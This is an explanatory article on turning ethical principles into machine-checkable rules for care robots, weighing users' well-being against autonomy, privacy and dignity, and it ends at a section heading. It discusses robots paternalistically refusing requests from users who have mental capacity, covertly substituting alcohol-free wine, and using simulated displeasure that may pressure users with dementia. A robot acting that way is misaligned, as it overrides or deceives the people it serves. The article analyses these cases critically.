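# Encoding social and ethical norms for robots that support vulnerable users: balancing well-being against other principles

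## What does a support robot have to balance?

Support robots help people with everyday activities such as dressing, eating, exercising and calling for help. Most of their intended users need assistance because of age, illness, disability or cognitive impairment. Researchers in engineering, law and philosophy are working out how to state the social and ethical norms for these robots precisely enough for software to apply. The norms often conflict. An action good for the user's health may go against the user's wishes, privacy or dignity, and the right choice depends on the situation.

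*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of this problem, a rule for a robot that helps a person to dress at home. When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them. If the user is undressed, it leaves them closed and explains why. If the user is undressed but highly distressed, it opens them.

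Opening the curtains on request favours autonomy, the user's authority to make decisions about their own life. Keeping them closed when the user is undressed puts privacy ahead of autonomy, and telling the user why serves explainability. But a refusal may badly upset the user, a psychological harm that Townsend and colleagues rate as severe. They therefore added the exception for distress, which puts avoiding harm and respecting the user's choice ahead of privacy.

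People could dispute the choices in even this small rule. The robot protects the user's privacy against the user's own request for open curtains, and whether it may do so at all is open to moral argument. Under the rule, the robot also refuses a user who calmly repeats the request but opens the curtains for one who becomes highly distressed. The rule could also include more exceptions. Townsend and colleagues mention the case of a dark room at night, where open curtains expose nobody.

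### The principles

In this field, a principle is a general moral or legal consideration that counts for or against an action but does not settle the matter on its own. Six principles recur in work on support robots. The definitions below broadly follow Townsend and colleagues, and the examples come from their dressing robot and their discussion of adult care.

| Principle | Meaning | What a robot might do |
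|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Doing the user good | Help the user to dress and monitor the user's health |
| Non-maleficence | Avoiding physical and psychological harm | Contact a support team when the user is in distress |
| Autonomy | Respecting the user's authority over the user's own life, including decisions that are bad for health | Follow spoken instructions, and not dress a user who withholds agreement |
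| Dignity | Treating the user respectfully, with regard to social and cultural sensitivities | Use the title that the user prefers, such as Professor or Rabbi |
| Privacy | Limiting intrusion on the user's personal space and protecting personal data | Close the curtains before dressing, and collect only the data it needs |
| Explainability | Informing the user about the robot's inferences and the reasons for its actions | Tell the user that software is monitoring for signs of distress |

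Beneficence and non-maleficence both concern well-being, meaning how well the user's life and health go. The typical conflict is between well-being and one of the other principles, but in the curtain rule autonomy conflicts with privacy, and the action that serves autonomy also serves well-being. The principles also overlap, so a single action can fall under several of them. For example, English regulations on care services, which Townsend and colleagues cite, describe dignified treatment partly in terms of privacy, autonomy and independence.

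How much a principle matters depends on the circumstances. The importance of privacy, for example, can depend on who receives the data. Healthcare in Europe's *Study explores openness for home-care use* describes a survey on home-care robots that Chiba University researchers ran in Japan. About 80% of users would let health professionals use data such as their voice and vital signs for research, but the figure fell to 40–50% when the recipient was a robotics company. A rule that simply permitted or forbade data sharing would ignore this difference.

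### Vulnerability and dependence

A user is vulnerable when an impairment makes it harder to avoid harm or to insist on their own wishes. The impairment may be physical, as with a person who cannot get up after a fall, or cognitive, as with a person who forgets to eat. The type of impairment affects how the robot should behave. A wheelchair user with full mental capacity may need help opening the curtains but not deciding whether to open them. Mental capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Someone with dementia may lack it for some decisions and still be able to give or refuse assent, which is agreement expressed in the moment that may fall short of informed consent.

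The more a user depends on a robot, the more harm it can do, both by refusing requests and by always accepting the user's refusals. If it refuses to open the curtains for someone who can't reach them, that person has to wait until someone else arrives. But if it accepts every refusal, it may leave a user hungry or injured with nobody else there to notice. Often nobody else is available. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) portrays Brenda and Brian Marquis, a New Hampshire couple who both have physical and cognitive disabilities. Brenda began looking into robots because they could not recruit enough home carers.

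Care robots also work close to the body and in private rooms, where a clumsy choice does more damage than it would in a warehouse, as Townsend and colleagues point out. Some older people share this concern. In a small survey of 104 South Koreans aged 65 and over in The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026), 31.7% worried about robots touching their bodies, and 29.8% worried that fewer people would visit them.

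### Principles that count without deciding

The British philosopher W. D. Ross gave the standard account of how a consideration can carry moral weight without being decisive. He called such considerations prima facie duties, which bind a person unless another duty weighs more in the situation at hand. He listed seven: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, benevolence, self-improvement and non-maleficence. Townsend and colleagues start from this list and add principles from medical ethics and law, including autonomy, privacy and dignity.

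They do not rank the principles. If a user refuses to take medicine, respect for autonomy is a reason to accept the refusal, and preventing harm is a reason not to. Whichever principle prevails, the other still matters and may prevail when the facts change. The curtain rule works the same way, since the user's instruction takes effect again as soon as the user is dressed. Townsend and colleagues hold that people can reasonably judge which principle matters more in a given context, even without a common scale for measuring both.

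Some philosophers think that a list of several principles derives from a more basic one. Utilitarians, for example, derive every principle from benevolence. Townsend and colleagues reply that this dispute is about which principles are fundamental, and that both sides can accept the longer list as true. This reply is convincing when the task is to identify concerns, because a designer who works from a long list will overlook fewer of them. It helps less when two principles conflict. A single underlying principle would at least supply a method for resolving the conflict, whereas an unranked list leaves that to the judgement of whoever writes the rules.

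### Rules with exceptions that a program can check

A rule with exceptions has a trigger, a default response and one or more "unless" clauses, each of which cancels or replaces the response before it. This structure suits prima facie duties because the default expresses the principle that normally prevails, and each exception describes a situation in which another principle prevails.

Townsend and colleagues call their version SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. They show with the example of dignity how one value can appear under all five labels:

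- **Social:** the robot addresses the user by the preferred title.
- **Legal:** it keeps sensitive personal information confidential unless the user permits disclosure.
- **Ethical:** it lets users do what they prefer to do themselves, such as making their own tea.
- **Empathetic:** it leaves doors open so that the user can move about freely.
- **Cultural:** it helps with religious clothing as part of the care routine.

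Townsend and colleagues want empathy from the people who design and program a robot. They do not expect to build it into the machine, so the word "empathetic" does not imply that the robot feels anything.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes SLEEC rules as specifying how a system responds to particular conditions while it pursues goals that the rules do not define. Writing the rules requires consulting users, carers, lawyers and engineers, and using formal logic to give several stacked exceptions an exact meaning.

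A rule is machine-checkable when a program can determine what the rule requires in a given situation and whether a robot's design obeys it. "Keep the curtains closed while the user is undressed" is precise enough if the robot can detect undress, but "Respect the user's privacy" is too vague. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti et al., 2026) gives an example of checking a design against a rule, in which a home robot must call emergency support within four minutes of finding its user on the floor. In one candidate design, finishing the current task took priority, and the checking program found a sequence of events in which the robot kept fetching ingredients for a meal and called too late.

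Such a check compares a design with a rule but cannot establish that the rule is good. A set of rules also does not cover everything in the principle behind it. Townsend and colleagues themselves caution that rules about privacy capture some key features of privacy and leave others out.

### Three example robots

Three robots serve as the main worked examples in this literature.

Townsend and colleagues' dressing robot handles clothing close to the user's body and tracks their posture with cameras. It takes spoken commands, controls the curtains and lights, reads health data from the user's smart watch and can contact a human support team. In 2022 the robot was still under development, and its rules were written to demonstrate a method.

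ALMI, short for Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction, is a prototype home assistant for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It runs on TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, made by PAL Robotics. Calinescu and colleagues describe two tasks for the robot, helping to cook a simple pasta dish and calling for help after a fall or in a fire. The project defined both tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

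De Sanctis and colleagues present a reference scenario for research in which a humanoid robot guides people with diabetes through exercises and a strict diet in a rehabilitation centre. Under one of its nine rules, the robot declines requests for food between meals and explains why. If the patient's glucose is low, it instead provides an approved snack and informs a nurse. They acknowledge that refusing takes away some of the patient's autonomy and dignity. They demonstrated one of the nine rules on a real humanoid, PAL Robotics' ARI, and report no trial with patients.

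### What care robots do today

The machines now in use are mostly simpler. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (MHLW) surveyed care services across the country between September and November 2025, and its *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業一式* (2026) gives figures for 4,502 of them. Of these services, 28.1% used monitoring devices, 18.0% used bathing aids and 9.9% used aids for lifting or transferring people. Communication devices were used by 2.1%, and devices that support people with dementia by 0.9%. Only about a third of the services approached replied, and those with equipment may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower.

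Monitoring devices are far more common in institutions than in private homes. According to MHLW's *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026), which breaks the same survey down by type of service, 47.2% of residential and overnight facilities had them, up from 30.0% in fiscal 2022, compared with 3.1% of home-visit services. A monitoring device typically alerts a member of staff, who decides what to do, so staff still do most of the balancing between principles.

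Some care homes use robots that interact with residents. *Wie Roboter den Alltag älterer Menschen verändern* (Chen, 2026) describes a home in Wuzhen, in eastern China, where robots deliver meals and a small robot leads group exercises. A mobile shower system there lets one carer bathe a bedridden resident, a job that used to take two. For *How large is China's companion robot market?*, Li, Chen and Yu (2026) watched robots recite poetry, lead tai chi and play Chinese chess in a Shenzhen nursing home. Both reports appeared in Chinese state media and feature showcase institutions, so they show that such uses occur but not how common they are.

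Robots that handle a person's body are still mostly a research subject. The Korea Daily reports that a Cornell University team placed a feeding robot in a home for a month, and that researchers at Waseda University are working on humanoids that dress people and change their posture. According to ABC News, humanoids are still far from useful in most homes, and one that falls over is a physical danger to people with limited mobility. Many older Americans own nothing closer to a care robot than a robotic vacuum cleaner or a smart speaker.

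A University of New Hampshire laboratory is piloting a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 in the home of Brian Marquis, who has dementia. Several times a day, the robot reminds him to eat lunch, drink water and take medication. Before starting an exercise video, it asks whether he wants to exercise and waits for a yes or a no. Well-being and autonomy can conflict even if the robot never touches him. A rule for this robot would have to specify what it does when he says no to lunch and how many times it may ask again.

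## When may a robot put a user's well-being above the user's own wishes?

Asking Brian Marquis a second time whether he wants lunch interferes little with his life. Refusing to bring him something he asked for, or calling a nurse after he said not to, would interfere much more. Philosophers call an act paternalistic when it overrides or bypasses a person's wishes for that person's own good. Whether a robot may ever act paternalistically depends on what gives a wish its authority, and on whether a machine may do everything a human carer may do.

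### Soft and hard paternalism

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism. A soft paternalist intervenes only when someone's choice is not fully their own because they are uninformed or lack the mental capacity to make it. A hard paternalist will also override an informed choice by someone with full capacity. John Stuart Mill gave the classic illustration in 1859. A man is about to step onto a bridge that he does not know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a bystander may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the man knows about the danger and still wants to cross, soft paternalism gives no reason to stop him.

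Applied to a support robot, the argument for soft paternalism runs as follows:

1. A user's wish has authority because it expresses the user's own judgement about their life.
2. A wish that rests on a factual mistake, or on an inability to understand and weigh the decision, does not fully express that judgement.
3. People who take on someone's care have a duty to protect that person from serious harm, and a robot that works for them should act in line with this duty.
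4. So the robot may go against such a wish to prevent serious harm, provided that no milder step would work.

Under the condition about milder steps, a robot whose user is merely uninformed should explain the danger and then do as the user asks, because information corrects a factual mistake. The premise about wishes that do not express a judgement is the weakest. A person with dementia may be unable to weigh the risk of a fall but still know that they hate being lifted. That dislike is a reason against lifting them, even if it is not a considered decision.

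Hard paternalism needs different premises:

1. Life and health are good for a person whether or not the person values them at the time.
2. Some informed choices do great and lasting damage for a small gain, and the damage can include losing the ability to make later choices.
3. Intervening is right when the good that it protects clearly outweighs the control that the person loses.
4. So the robot may sometimes override an informed choice by a user with capacity.

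Opponents mostly reject the premise that control over one's life is one benefit among several, which a large enough gain in health could outweigh. They hold that autonomy determines who makes the decision, and that knowing more about someone's health does not entitle anyone to decide for them. Defenders point to seat-belt laws, which most people accept even though they override the choices of informed adults. The comparison gives only limited support to a paternalistic robot, because legislators debate a seat-belt law in public and apply it to everybody, whereas a robot would apply its designer's or installer's idea of health to one person at home.

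### The fourth glass of wine

An elderly person at home asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, ask whether a robot that fetches it is contributing to a poor health choice or just doing its job. They use the case to argue against giving robots ethical reasoning, because nobody can program a robot to tell good requests from bad ones without first knowing which are which. But a robot without ethical reasoning still has to respond to the request, and if it always fetches the wine, its designers have already decided in favour of the request.

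For a soft paternalist, the answer depends on whether the drinker has capacity and knows the risks. If so, the robot should bring the wine. If he has forgotten that his new tablets react badly with alcohol, it should remind him and then accept his answer. If he is too confused or too drunk to follow the reminder, it may hold the wine back until he can. A hard paternalist could refuse in all these cases, but only if the expected harm is large. One more glass seldom does serious, lasting damage, so hard paternalism is easier to justify for months of heavy drinking than for a single request.

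Several researchers in machine ethics, the study of how machines themselves could behave ethically, answered the case in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who have been developing an eldercare robot guided by prima facie duties, see a conflict between respect for autonomy and the duty to prevent harm. They consider the instructions of the patient's doctor an important factor. If the doctor has told the robot to contact her when the patient starts to drink heavily, because this could signal depression or interfere with his medication, they think the robot should contact her and withhold the wine. This rule is workable, but it leaves out whether the patient agreed to it. If he has capacity and did not agree, the robot is carrying out hard paternalism on the doctor's behalf.

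The philosopher Erica Neely thinks the answer depends on what the robot is for. A utility robot extends its owner's reach, like the grabbers people use to get things off high shelves, so it should bring the wine if asked. A care robot's job is to look after the person's health, so it should probably refuse. Neely argues that the person implicitly consented in advance to some paternalism by accepting the care robot. But Neely adds that patients may refuse or withdraw from treatment, and that in palliative care, where the aim is comfort, the harm to health may hardly matter.

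Prior consent is a strong reason to override a user's current wishes when the consent was specific. If a man told the robot last week to stop him after three glasses of wine, the robot helps him keep to his own plan by refusing him a fourth. Consent to having a care robot in the house is much vaguer. People may also accept a robot because the alternative is leaving home, and an agreement made under that pressure is little evidence that they want the robot to limit their drinking.

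Adam Poulsen, who designs elderly care robots, wants designers to build robots that put well-being before pleasure. This settles the drinker's case only if his request is treated as a wish for pleasure, and he may care just as much about not having to ask a machine's permission in his own home. Members of the public also seem to consider ownership. Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink?* reports a poll on a similar case, in which the answer depended on whether the patient owned the robot. Ownership is a poor guide to whether a drink would harm the patient, but it may roughly indicate whose purposes the robot serves.

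### Refusal in medical ethics and law

In medical ethics, an informed adult with capacity may refuse treatment, even life-saving treatment. Doctors may advise and try to persuade the patient, but they may not override a valid refusal. The difficult question is therefore whether the person has capacity, and the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives detailed rules for deciding this in England and Wales.

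Under the Act, an adult must be assumed to have capacity until it is established that they lack it. They may be treated as unable to decide only after all practicable steps to help them have failed, and an unwise decision is not enough to show a lack of capacity. According to the official notes on the Act, these steps could include finding a setting where the person is comfortable or bringing in an expert to help them express their views.

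According to *The Interaction Between Alcohol & Capacity*, by the law firm Nelsons, a person lacks capacity for a decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use it or communicate a decision. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities. East Sussex County Council's *Factsheet* on the Act explains that assessors must apply the test to the particular decision at the time the person has to make it. In the wine case, the drinker's capacity may change during the evening because the first three glasses affect how well he can think about the fourth.

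In 2020, a real case about drinking reached the Court of Protection, which decides questions about mental capacity. 39 Essex Chambers' *London Borough of Tower Hamlets v PB* (2020) describes a 52-year-old man with alcohol-related brain damage. His local authority had placed him in supported living, with a care package meant to keep him away from alcohol. Laura Wares writes in Local Government Lawyer that during a later trial of limited drinking, he sometimes left the property, came back drunk and abused his carers.

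The judge, Mr Justice Hayden, found that PB had capacity to decide about his residence and care. A summary of *London Borough of Tower Hamlets v PB* (2020) reproduces his guidance that the court's duty to protect a person extends to protecting their autonomy. He said the instinct to protect vulnerable people must not override their right to make even potentially catastrophic decisions when they have capacity, and added, "Misguided paternalism has no place in the Court of Protection". If a council may not control the drinking of a man with capacity, even given PB's history, a robot's manufacturer has little ground for stopping a user with capacity from drinking a fourth glass.

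When someone lacks capacity, others must decide in the person's best interests and consider the least restrictive option first. Best interests cover more than health. Cheshire East Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* page lists the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and the views of people close to them. A man who has drunk wine with dinner for fifty years may therefore get his usual glass even if he can no longer weigh the risks.

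The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the United Kingdom ratified in 2009, challenges this arrangement. Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must give them access to support in using it. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that states should replace substituted decisions, which someone else makes in a person's best interests, with supported decisions, which the person makes with help. If nobody can find out what the person wants despite serious efforts, the committee says others should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences.

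The argument for this view starts from equality. Everybody relies on advice when making hard decisions, and nobody else loses the right to decide because they decide badly. Taking that right away because of a cognitive impairment is therefore discrimination, and people who need more help deciding should get it. Critics reply that some people cannot form or express a stable wish, and that anyone who interprets their will is in fact deciding for them. This objection has force for people with very severe impairments, but less for the many users who can decide once someone slows down and explains.

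The English rules and the convention would often lead a robot to behave the same way, since both require it to first help the user decide. It could show how many glasses the user has had, explain the doctor's advice in simple words or offer to phone a friend. The two differ when this help is not enough for the user to decide. Under the Act, a carer could withhold the wine in the user's best interests after considering the user's wishes. In the committee's view, the carer would have to work out what the user would choose and accept that choice, even if it was bad for the user's health.

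### Positions on care robots

Sharkey and Sharkey (2012) assume that society has a duty to look after the emotional and psychological well-being of all its citizens. They weigh this duty against prima facie rights to privacy, personal liberty and social contact, and hold that the right balance depends partly on the age and mental faculties of the person receiving care.

Monitoring equipment can threaten both privacy and liberty. A robot that watches for falls may also watch someone bathe, and a person with Alzheimer's disease may forget that it is there. A robot that recognises hazards can switch off a cooker, but with a small extension it could also stop someone from climbing on a chair or leaving the flat. Each intervention prevents some harm, but together they could leave a person confined by a machine because of sensors that are sometimes wrong about what is dangerous.

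Designers can avoid some conflicts between a user's well-being and wishes by using graduated responses. In a smart home that engineers built for one man with dementia, the system turned off the cooker and taps if he left them running, but he could override this. If he approached the front door at night, the system played a recording of his daughter's voice encouraging him to go back to bed, but it did not physically stop him from leaving. It alerted staff only if he ignored the recording and went out.

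*Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (Sorell and Draper, 2014) goes further in the user's favour. Its framework was written for ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted the Care-O-bot robot as a home companion. The framework's six values are autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. Sorell and Draper define autonomy as being able to set goals and choose means, and independence as being able to achieve those goals without other people's permission, help or resources. An older person can therefore be fully autonomous and still depend on others for nearly everything.

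Sorell and Draper argue mainly from equal treatment. Other adults may take risks with their health and choose companions their families disapprove of. Old age would justify different treatment only if it made people less able to run their own lives, and frailty or ordinary forgetfulness does not. So autonomy should normally prevail over safety when the likely harm is minor or survivable. Sorell and Draper suggest, for example, that someone who would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame should be able to turn off the robot's reminders about it.

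They accept that a robot should not obey a user who asks to be dropped from a balcony, because it would normally have no way to tell whether the request was competent and autonomous. They also allow that a robot may sometimes report a fall against the user's wishes. Both exceptions are sensible, but they show that designers who treat autonomy as the "ruling value" still have a good deal of balancing to do. The framework assumes that users have nearly full cognitive function, so it gives little guidance for people with dementia.

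Care ethicists doubt that a user's wishes, considered alone, are the right starting point. They hold that good care depends on attention and responsiveness between particular people, and that a person's ability to choose develops within those relationships. *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care* (Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues, 2023) applies the political theorist Joan Tronto's version of care ethics to robots in residential care homes. *Carebots and caregivers* (Vallor, 2011) argues that caring is also good for the carer, and that robots could deprive people of moral goods that come from looking after others.

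In the wine case, care ethics suggests finding out why the man wants another glass. If he is lonely, a visit might help him, while fetching or refusing the wine would do little. This approach improves on treating the request as a simple conflict between health and choice. However, relationships can be controlling, and a carer who claims to understand what someone "really" needs may be wrong or may be serving their own convenience. Sorell and Draper respond to the complaint that their framework is too individualistic and gives too little weight to carers' sacrifices by arguing that carers who want to veto an older person's decision should generally bear the burden of proof.

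Older people and carers seem to prefer negotiation to a robot that always overrides the user's wishes or always follows them. The ACCOMPANY project asked 21 focus groups, with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, about conflicts between values. Participants favoured compromise and persuasion, and saw a role for agreements that users and providers make before the robot enters the home.

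There is no agreement in the wider literature. For *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues searched four databases in early 2023, screened 1,518 publications and included 248. They identified at least 60 broad ethical aspects and sorted them into opportunities, hazards and unsettled questions. Many topics appear as both an opportunity and a hazard. For example, a robot may reduce a user's dependence on other people but make the user dependent on technology.

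Unsettled questions include when a robot may act without consent to protect someone, who should decide for people with cognitive impairments, and how much privacy users should give up for safety. Leineweber and colleagues did not weigh the arguments or assess the quality of the publications, so their count shows the range of concerns but not how serious each one is. They warn that much of the discussion is speculative, with little empirical support for many claims about quality of life. They covered only robots whose main purpose is social interaction, which leaves out machines that mainly lift or dress people.

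### Ranking, maximising or weighing principles

A designer who accepts that well-being sometimes comes before a user's wishes still has to decide how to write this into the robot's rules. Moral theory offers three main structures.

Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics are the best-known example of a fixed ranking. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. It must obey humans unless this breaks the law against harm, and it must protect itself unless this breaks either other law. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (Burton, Koenig and colleagues, 2017) includes a reviewer's summary of the laws' priorities, which puts human preservation first, then human obedience, then robot self-preservation.

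The ranking does badly on small harms, because even the user's most important wish could not outweigh a bruise. If a fourth glass harms the user at all, the robot must refuse, and the ban on harm through inaction would require it to take away a glass he poured for himself. Placing autonomy first does badly on serious harms, since the robot would then have to obey the request on the balcony.

Defenders reply that a ranking is predictable and that designers can confine it to serious dangers. Poulsen and colleagues cite Poulsen's example of an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering and speed but locks the controls when a collision is imminent. The ranking is convincing here because the danger is immediate and the loss of control is brief. In the wine case the harm is uncertain and gradual, so someone has to decide what counts as "serious", which requires the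 balancing that the ranking was supposed to avoid.

A utilitarian designer would give each possible outcome a value. For each action, the robot would multiply these values by their probabilities and add up the results, then choose the action with the highest total. Suppose the pleasure of the wine is worth 2 points, a bad fall is worth −60, and refusing scores zero. If the wine raises the chance of a fall by 5 percentage points, fetching it scores 2 − 3 = −1, and the robot refuses. If the increase is 3 percentage points, the score is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, and the robot fetches it. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small change in an uncertain estimate can reverse the decision. As Burton and colleagues point out, people can agree to seek the greatest good without knowing what goodness is or how to measure it.

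Maximising total well-being gives especially poor results when a robot could deceive the user successfully. A robot could secretly pour alcohol-free wine, which would protect the user's health and spare him the annoyance of a refusal. If he never noticed, the deception would produce the higher total. Defenders of this approach could include autonomy in the total, or count the loss of trust if people learn that care robots lie. Counting trust helps least with the users who most need protection, such as those with severe memory loss, because they are unlikely to discover the deception. Counting autonomy helps more, but the designer must then decide how much weight to give it, without guidance from the theory.

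Ross's prima facie duties, which are several principles with no fixed order, fit the wine case well because the right answer can depend on whether the request comes from a healthy man at a party, a patient on sedatives or someone in palliative care. They work badly when two reasonable people agree on every fact but still disagree about the answer. For example, a daughter and a nurse might both know that a man with mild dementia has had three glasses, sleeps badly after drinking and enjoys his evenings, yet only one of them would pour him more wine.

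Ross's defenders answer that the disagreement is real, and that a ranking or a formula only hides it in the order of the list or the choice of numbers. The Andersons conclude in their reply to the critique of artificial moral agents that machines should not act autonomously where there is no consensus about the right behaviour. That limit is reasonable for robots that act on their own initiative. It works less well for requests, because a robot that does nothing while it waits for a human is refusing the request in the meantime. Pluralism is still the best fit for support robots, because it takes account of both the user's well-being and the user's wishes, and makes designers say which facts change the answer. It also requires more work from designers than a ranking would, and gives users more reason to ask who weighed the two considerations.

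### May a robot do what a human carer may?

Even when a human carer would be right to intervene, a robot may be wrong to do so, depending on the kind of intervention.

**Refusing to help.** Refusing to help a user is normally easier to justify than stopping them, because it restricts them less. If a robot declines to fetch wine, the user can still get it themselves, unless the robot also locks the cabinet. But for someone who cannot leave bed, refusing to fetch the wine has the same result as locking it away. A rule that permits refusal should therefore depend on whether the user has another way to get what they want.

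A nurse may also refuse to take part in something that goes against her conscience, even if the patient is entitled to do it. A robot has no conscience to protect, so its refusal can be justified only by the user's own good, the user's earlier agreement or the protection of other people. Sorell and Draper accept a limited kind of refusal, in which a robot helps users stay mobile by leaving them to do tasks they could reasonably do themselves.

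**Coercion.** Physiotherapists coax patients through uncomfortable exercises and sometimes, as Sorell and Draper put it, coerce them paternalistically. Sorell and Draper suggest that whether a robot may do this could depend on what the user agreed to when the robot arrived. Such an agreement can justify persistent reminders, but it is a weak basis for force because patients may withdraw consent to treatment and a robot might not recognise that they have.

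English law also limits restraint. Under the Act, a carer may restrain someone who lacks capacity only if the carer reasonably believes that restraint is necessary to prevent harm, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. Parliament wrote this test for people, who can form such a belief and answer for it. *Should Care Robots Answer?* (2026) compares a human carer with the humanoid robot NAO in this respect. It accepts that a robot's programmed and learned decision structures can work like reasons, since they guide its actions and can supply explanations, but they involve no reflective judgement. A patient can persuade a human carer to reconsider restraint, but can persuade a robot only if its designers foresaw the objection. This is a good reason to leave restraint to people except in emergencies.

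A human carer who notices heavy drinking can decide whether to mention it, and to whom, but a robot may record everything and send it to people the user has never met. Sorell and Draper argue that robots should not normally report on users without permission, because privacy lets people discover their own limits. They recommend that the robot deal with problems on the spot where possible. If a bath overflows, the robot can cut off the water and ask the user what to do, and it only needs to contact an outsider if the user is incapacitated. By the same reasoning, the robot in the wine case should raise the drinking with the man before it calls his doctor, unless he has agreed to the call or is in immediate danger.

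Carers sometimes tell people with dementia untruths to comfort them, and robots can mislead users just by seeming alive. Leineweber and colleagues found indications in the literature that some benefits, such as lower stress and more communication with relatives, may be easier to achieve if carers tolerate some deception. It remains unresolved whether those benefits justify the deception. Machine ethicists also disagree in the collection by Poulsen and colleagues. The Andersons hold that it is wrong to fool vulnerable people into thinking that a robot has feelings for them. Alejandro Rosas, a philosopher, replies that mimicked feelings are not deceptive when the robot genuinely follows ethical principles in caring for the user.

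Rosas's reply works best for users who know that the feelings are simulated. Care-O-bot's designers gave its tablet a schematic face that shows "displeasure" when the user is too insistent, to help maintain the user's social skills. A user who understands the display can treat it as a prompt and ignore it, but one with dementia may believe that they have upset a companion and give up a reasonable request. The robot would then have overridden that user's wishes without openly refusing anything.

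## How are general principles turned into rules for a particular robot, and who decides?

Before Care-O-bot's tablet could show displeasure at an insistent user, its designers had to decide how much insistence was too much. Every rule for a support robot depends on choices like this, and a general principle such as autonomy does not settle them. Townsend and colleagues propose a five-stage process for making them:

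1. Identify the principles that matter for the robot.
2. Link the principles to what the robot can sense and do, and write simple preliminary rules.
3. Look for concerns, meaning ways in which a rule could damage a principle.
4. Identify conflicts between principles and resolve them where possible.
5. Refine the rule with exceptions, record their effects, and return to stage 3 with the longer rule.

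The team takes one preliminary rule at a time and moves to the next when nobody raises a further concern.

People do all the work of turning principles into rules. Townsend and colleagues give two reasons for not leaving it to a learning system. Machines were bad at moral and legal questions that depend on context, and families are likely to want assurance that moral principles govern a robot before they trust it with an elderly relative. The first reason dates from 2022 and weakens as AI improves, but the second still holds because a family can read and dispute a written rule however capable the robot is.

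### From a principle to a preliminary rule

In stage 1, the team collects principles from human rights treaties, statutes, professional codes, ethical theory, religious and cultural texts, and conversations with experts and the public. It also considers how the setting affects each principle. Privacy means something different for a robot that sees people undressed than for a program that approves loans. For the dressing robot, Townsend and colleagues select beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and privacy.

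A robot cannot detect autonomy, so stage 2 begins with proxies. A proxy is something observable that stands in for a principle. Townsend and colleagues use six in their example:

- **Autonomy:** the user's consent or assent, and the user's instructions.
- **Non-maleficence:** the user's physical health and psychological health.
- **Privacy:** not being seen undressed, and control over personal data.

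Engineers then list the robot's capabilities, and the stakeholders discuss how each one could serve or threaten a principle. Voice recognition serves autonomy because it lets the user give instructions. A call to the support team protects the user's health, but the user may be undressed when the robot calls, so the designers included a voice-only option. Small technical differences can matter. For example, an infrared motion sensor intrudes less on privacy than a camera that detects the same movement.

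The curtain rule starts from three of these items. The user's instruction is a proxy for autonomy, voice recognition lets the robot receive it, and the link to the home's automation system lets the robot carry it out. Together they give the preliminary rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. The same exercise produces other simple rules, such as telling the user when the robot cannot find a garment, and video-calling the support team when the user is distressed and fully dressed.

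The choice of proxy can determine whose autonomy the robot respects. Spoken instructions work well for people who speak clearly, but a robot that relied on them alone would treat a user who lost their speech after a stroke as if they had no wishes. The dressing robot also has a touch screen, which solves the problem for some users but not for those who can't move their arms.

### How concerns become exceptions

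Stage 3 tests the preliminary rule against the other principles. The robot helps someone dress, so the user may be undressed when they ask for open curtains, which raises a privacy concern. Townsend and colleagues keep the rule but mark it as needing more work. They suggest that teams also look for concerns with established tools, such as data-protection and human rights impact assessments.

In stage 4, the team asks whether the concern creates a conflict, meaning that two actions ought to be done but cannot both be done. The curtains cannot be both open, as instructed, and closed to protect privacy. The stakeholders then judge which principle matters more in this setting. Townsend and colleagues prioritize privacy during dressing, so they add the exception for a user who is undressed.

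In stage 5, the team labels the rule as social, legal, ethical or cultural and records whether each part helps or harms each principle. It rates the severity of the effects as high, moderate or low. Refusing an undressed user could cause severe distress, so the team returns the rule to stage 3 and adds a second exception.

| Version of the rule | Helps | Harms | Concern that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
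| Open the curtains when told to | Autonomy | Privacy, if the user is undressed | Other people may see the user |
| Unless the user is undressed: keep them closed and explain | Privacy, explainability | Autonomy, psychological health | The refusal may cause severe distress |
| Unless the user is highly distressed: open them | Autonomy, psychological health | Privacy | None that the example pursues |

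This record makes the rule easier to dispute. Someone who objects to the second exception can see that it depends on a judgement about how bad the distress would be, and can challenge that judgement directly.

However, the example considers only open or closed curtains, even though Townsend and colleagues say that teams may look for a compromise in stage 4. Opening the curtains exposes an undressed person who is already upset, and they may regret it once they calm down. A robot built to dress people could first offer a dressing gown, which would serve both principles. Teams that treat every concern as a choice between two actions will miss solutions like this.

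Another of their rules requires the robot to close the curtains before dressing the user, unless the home is on the third floor or higher. The exception gives the user more say, on the assumption that nobody can see in from that height. That assumption is false in a street of tower blocks, so whoever installs the robot would need to check the view from the window.

### When a rule changes the robot

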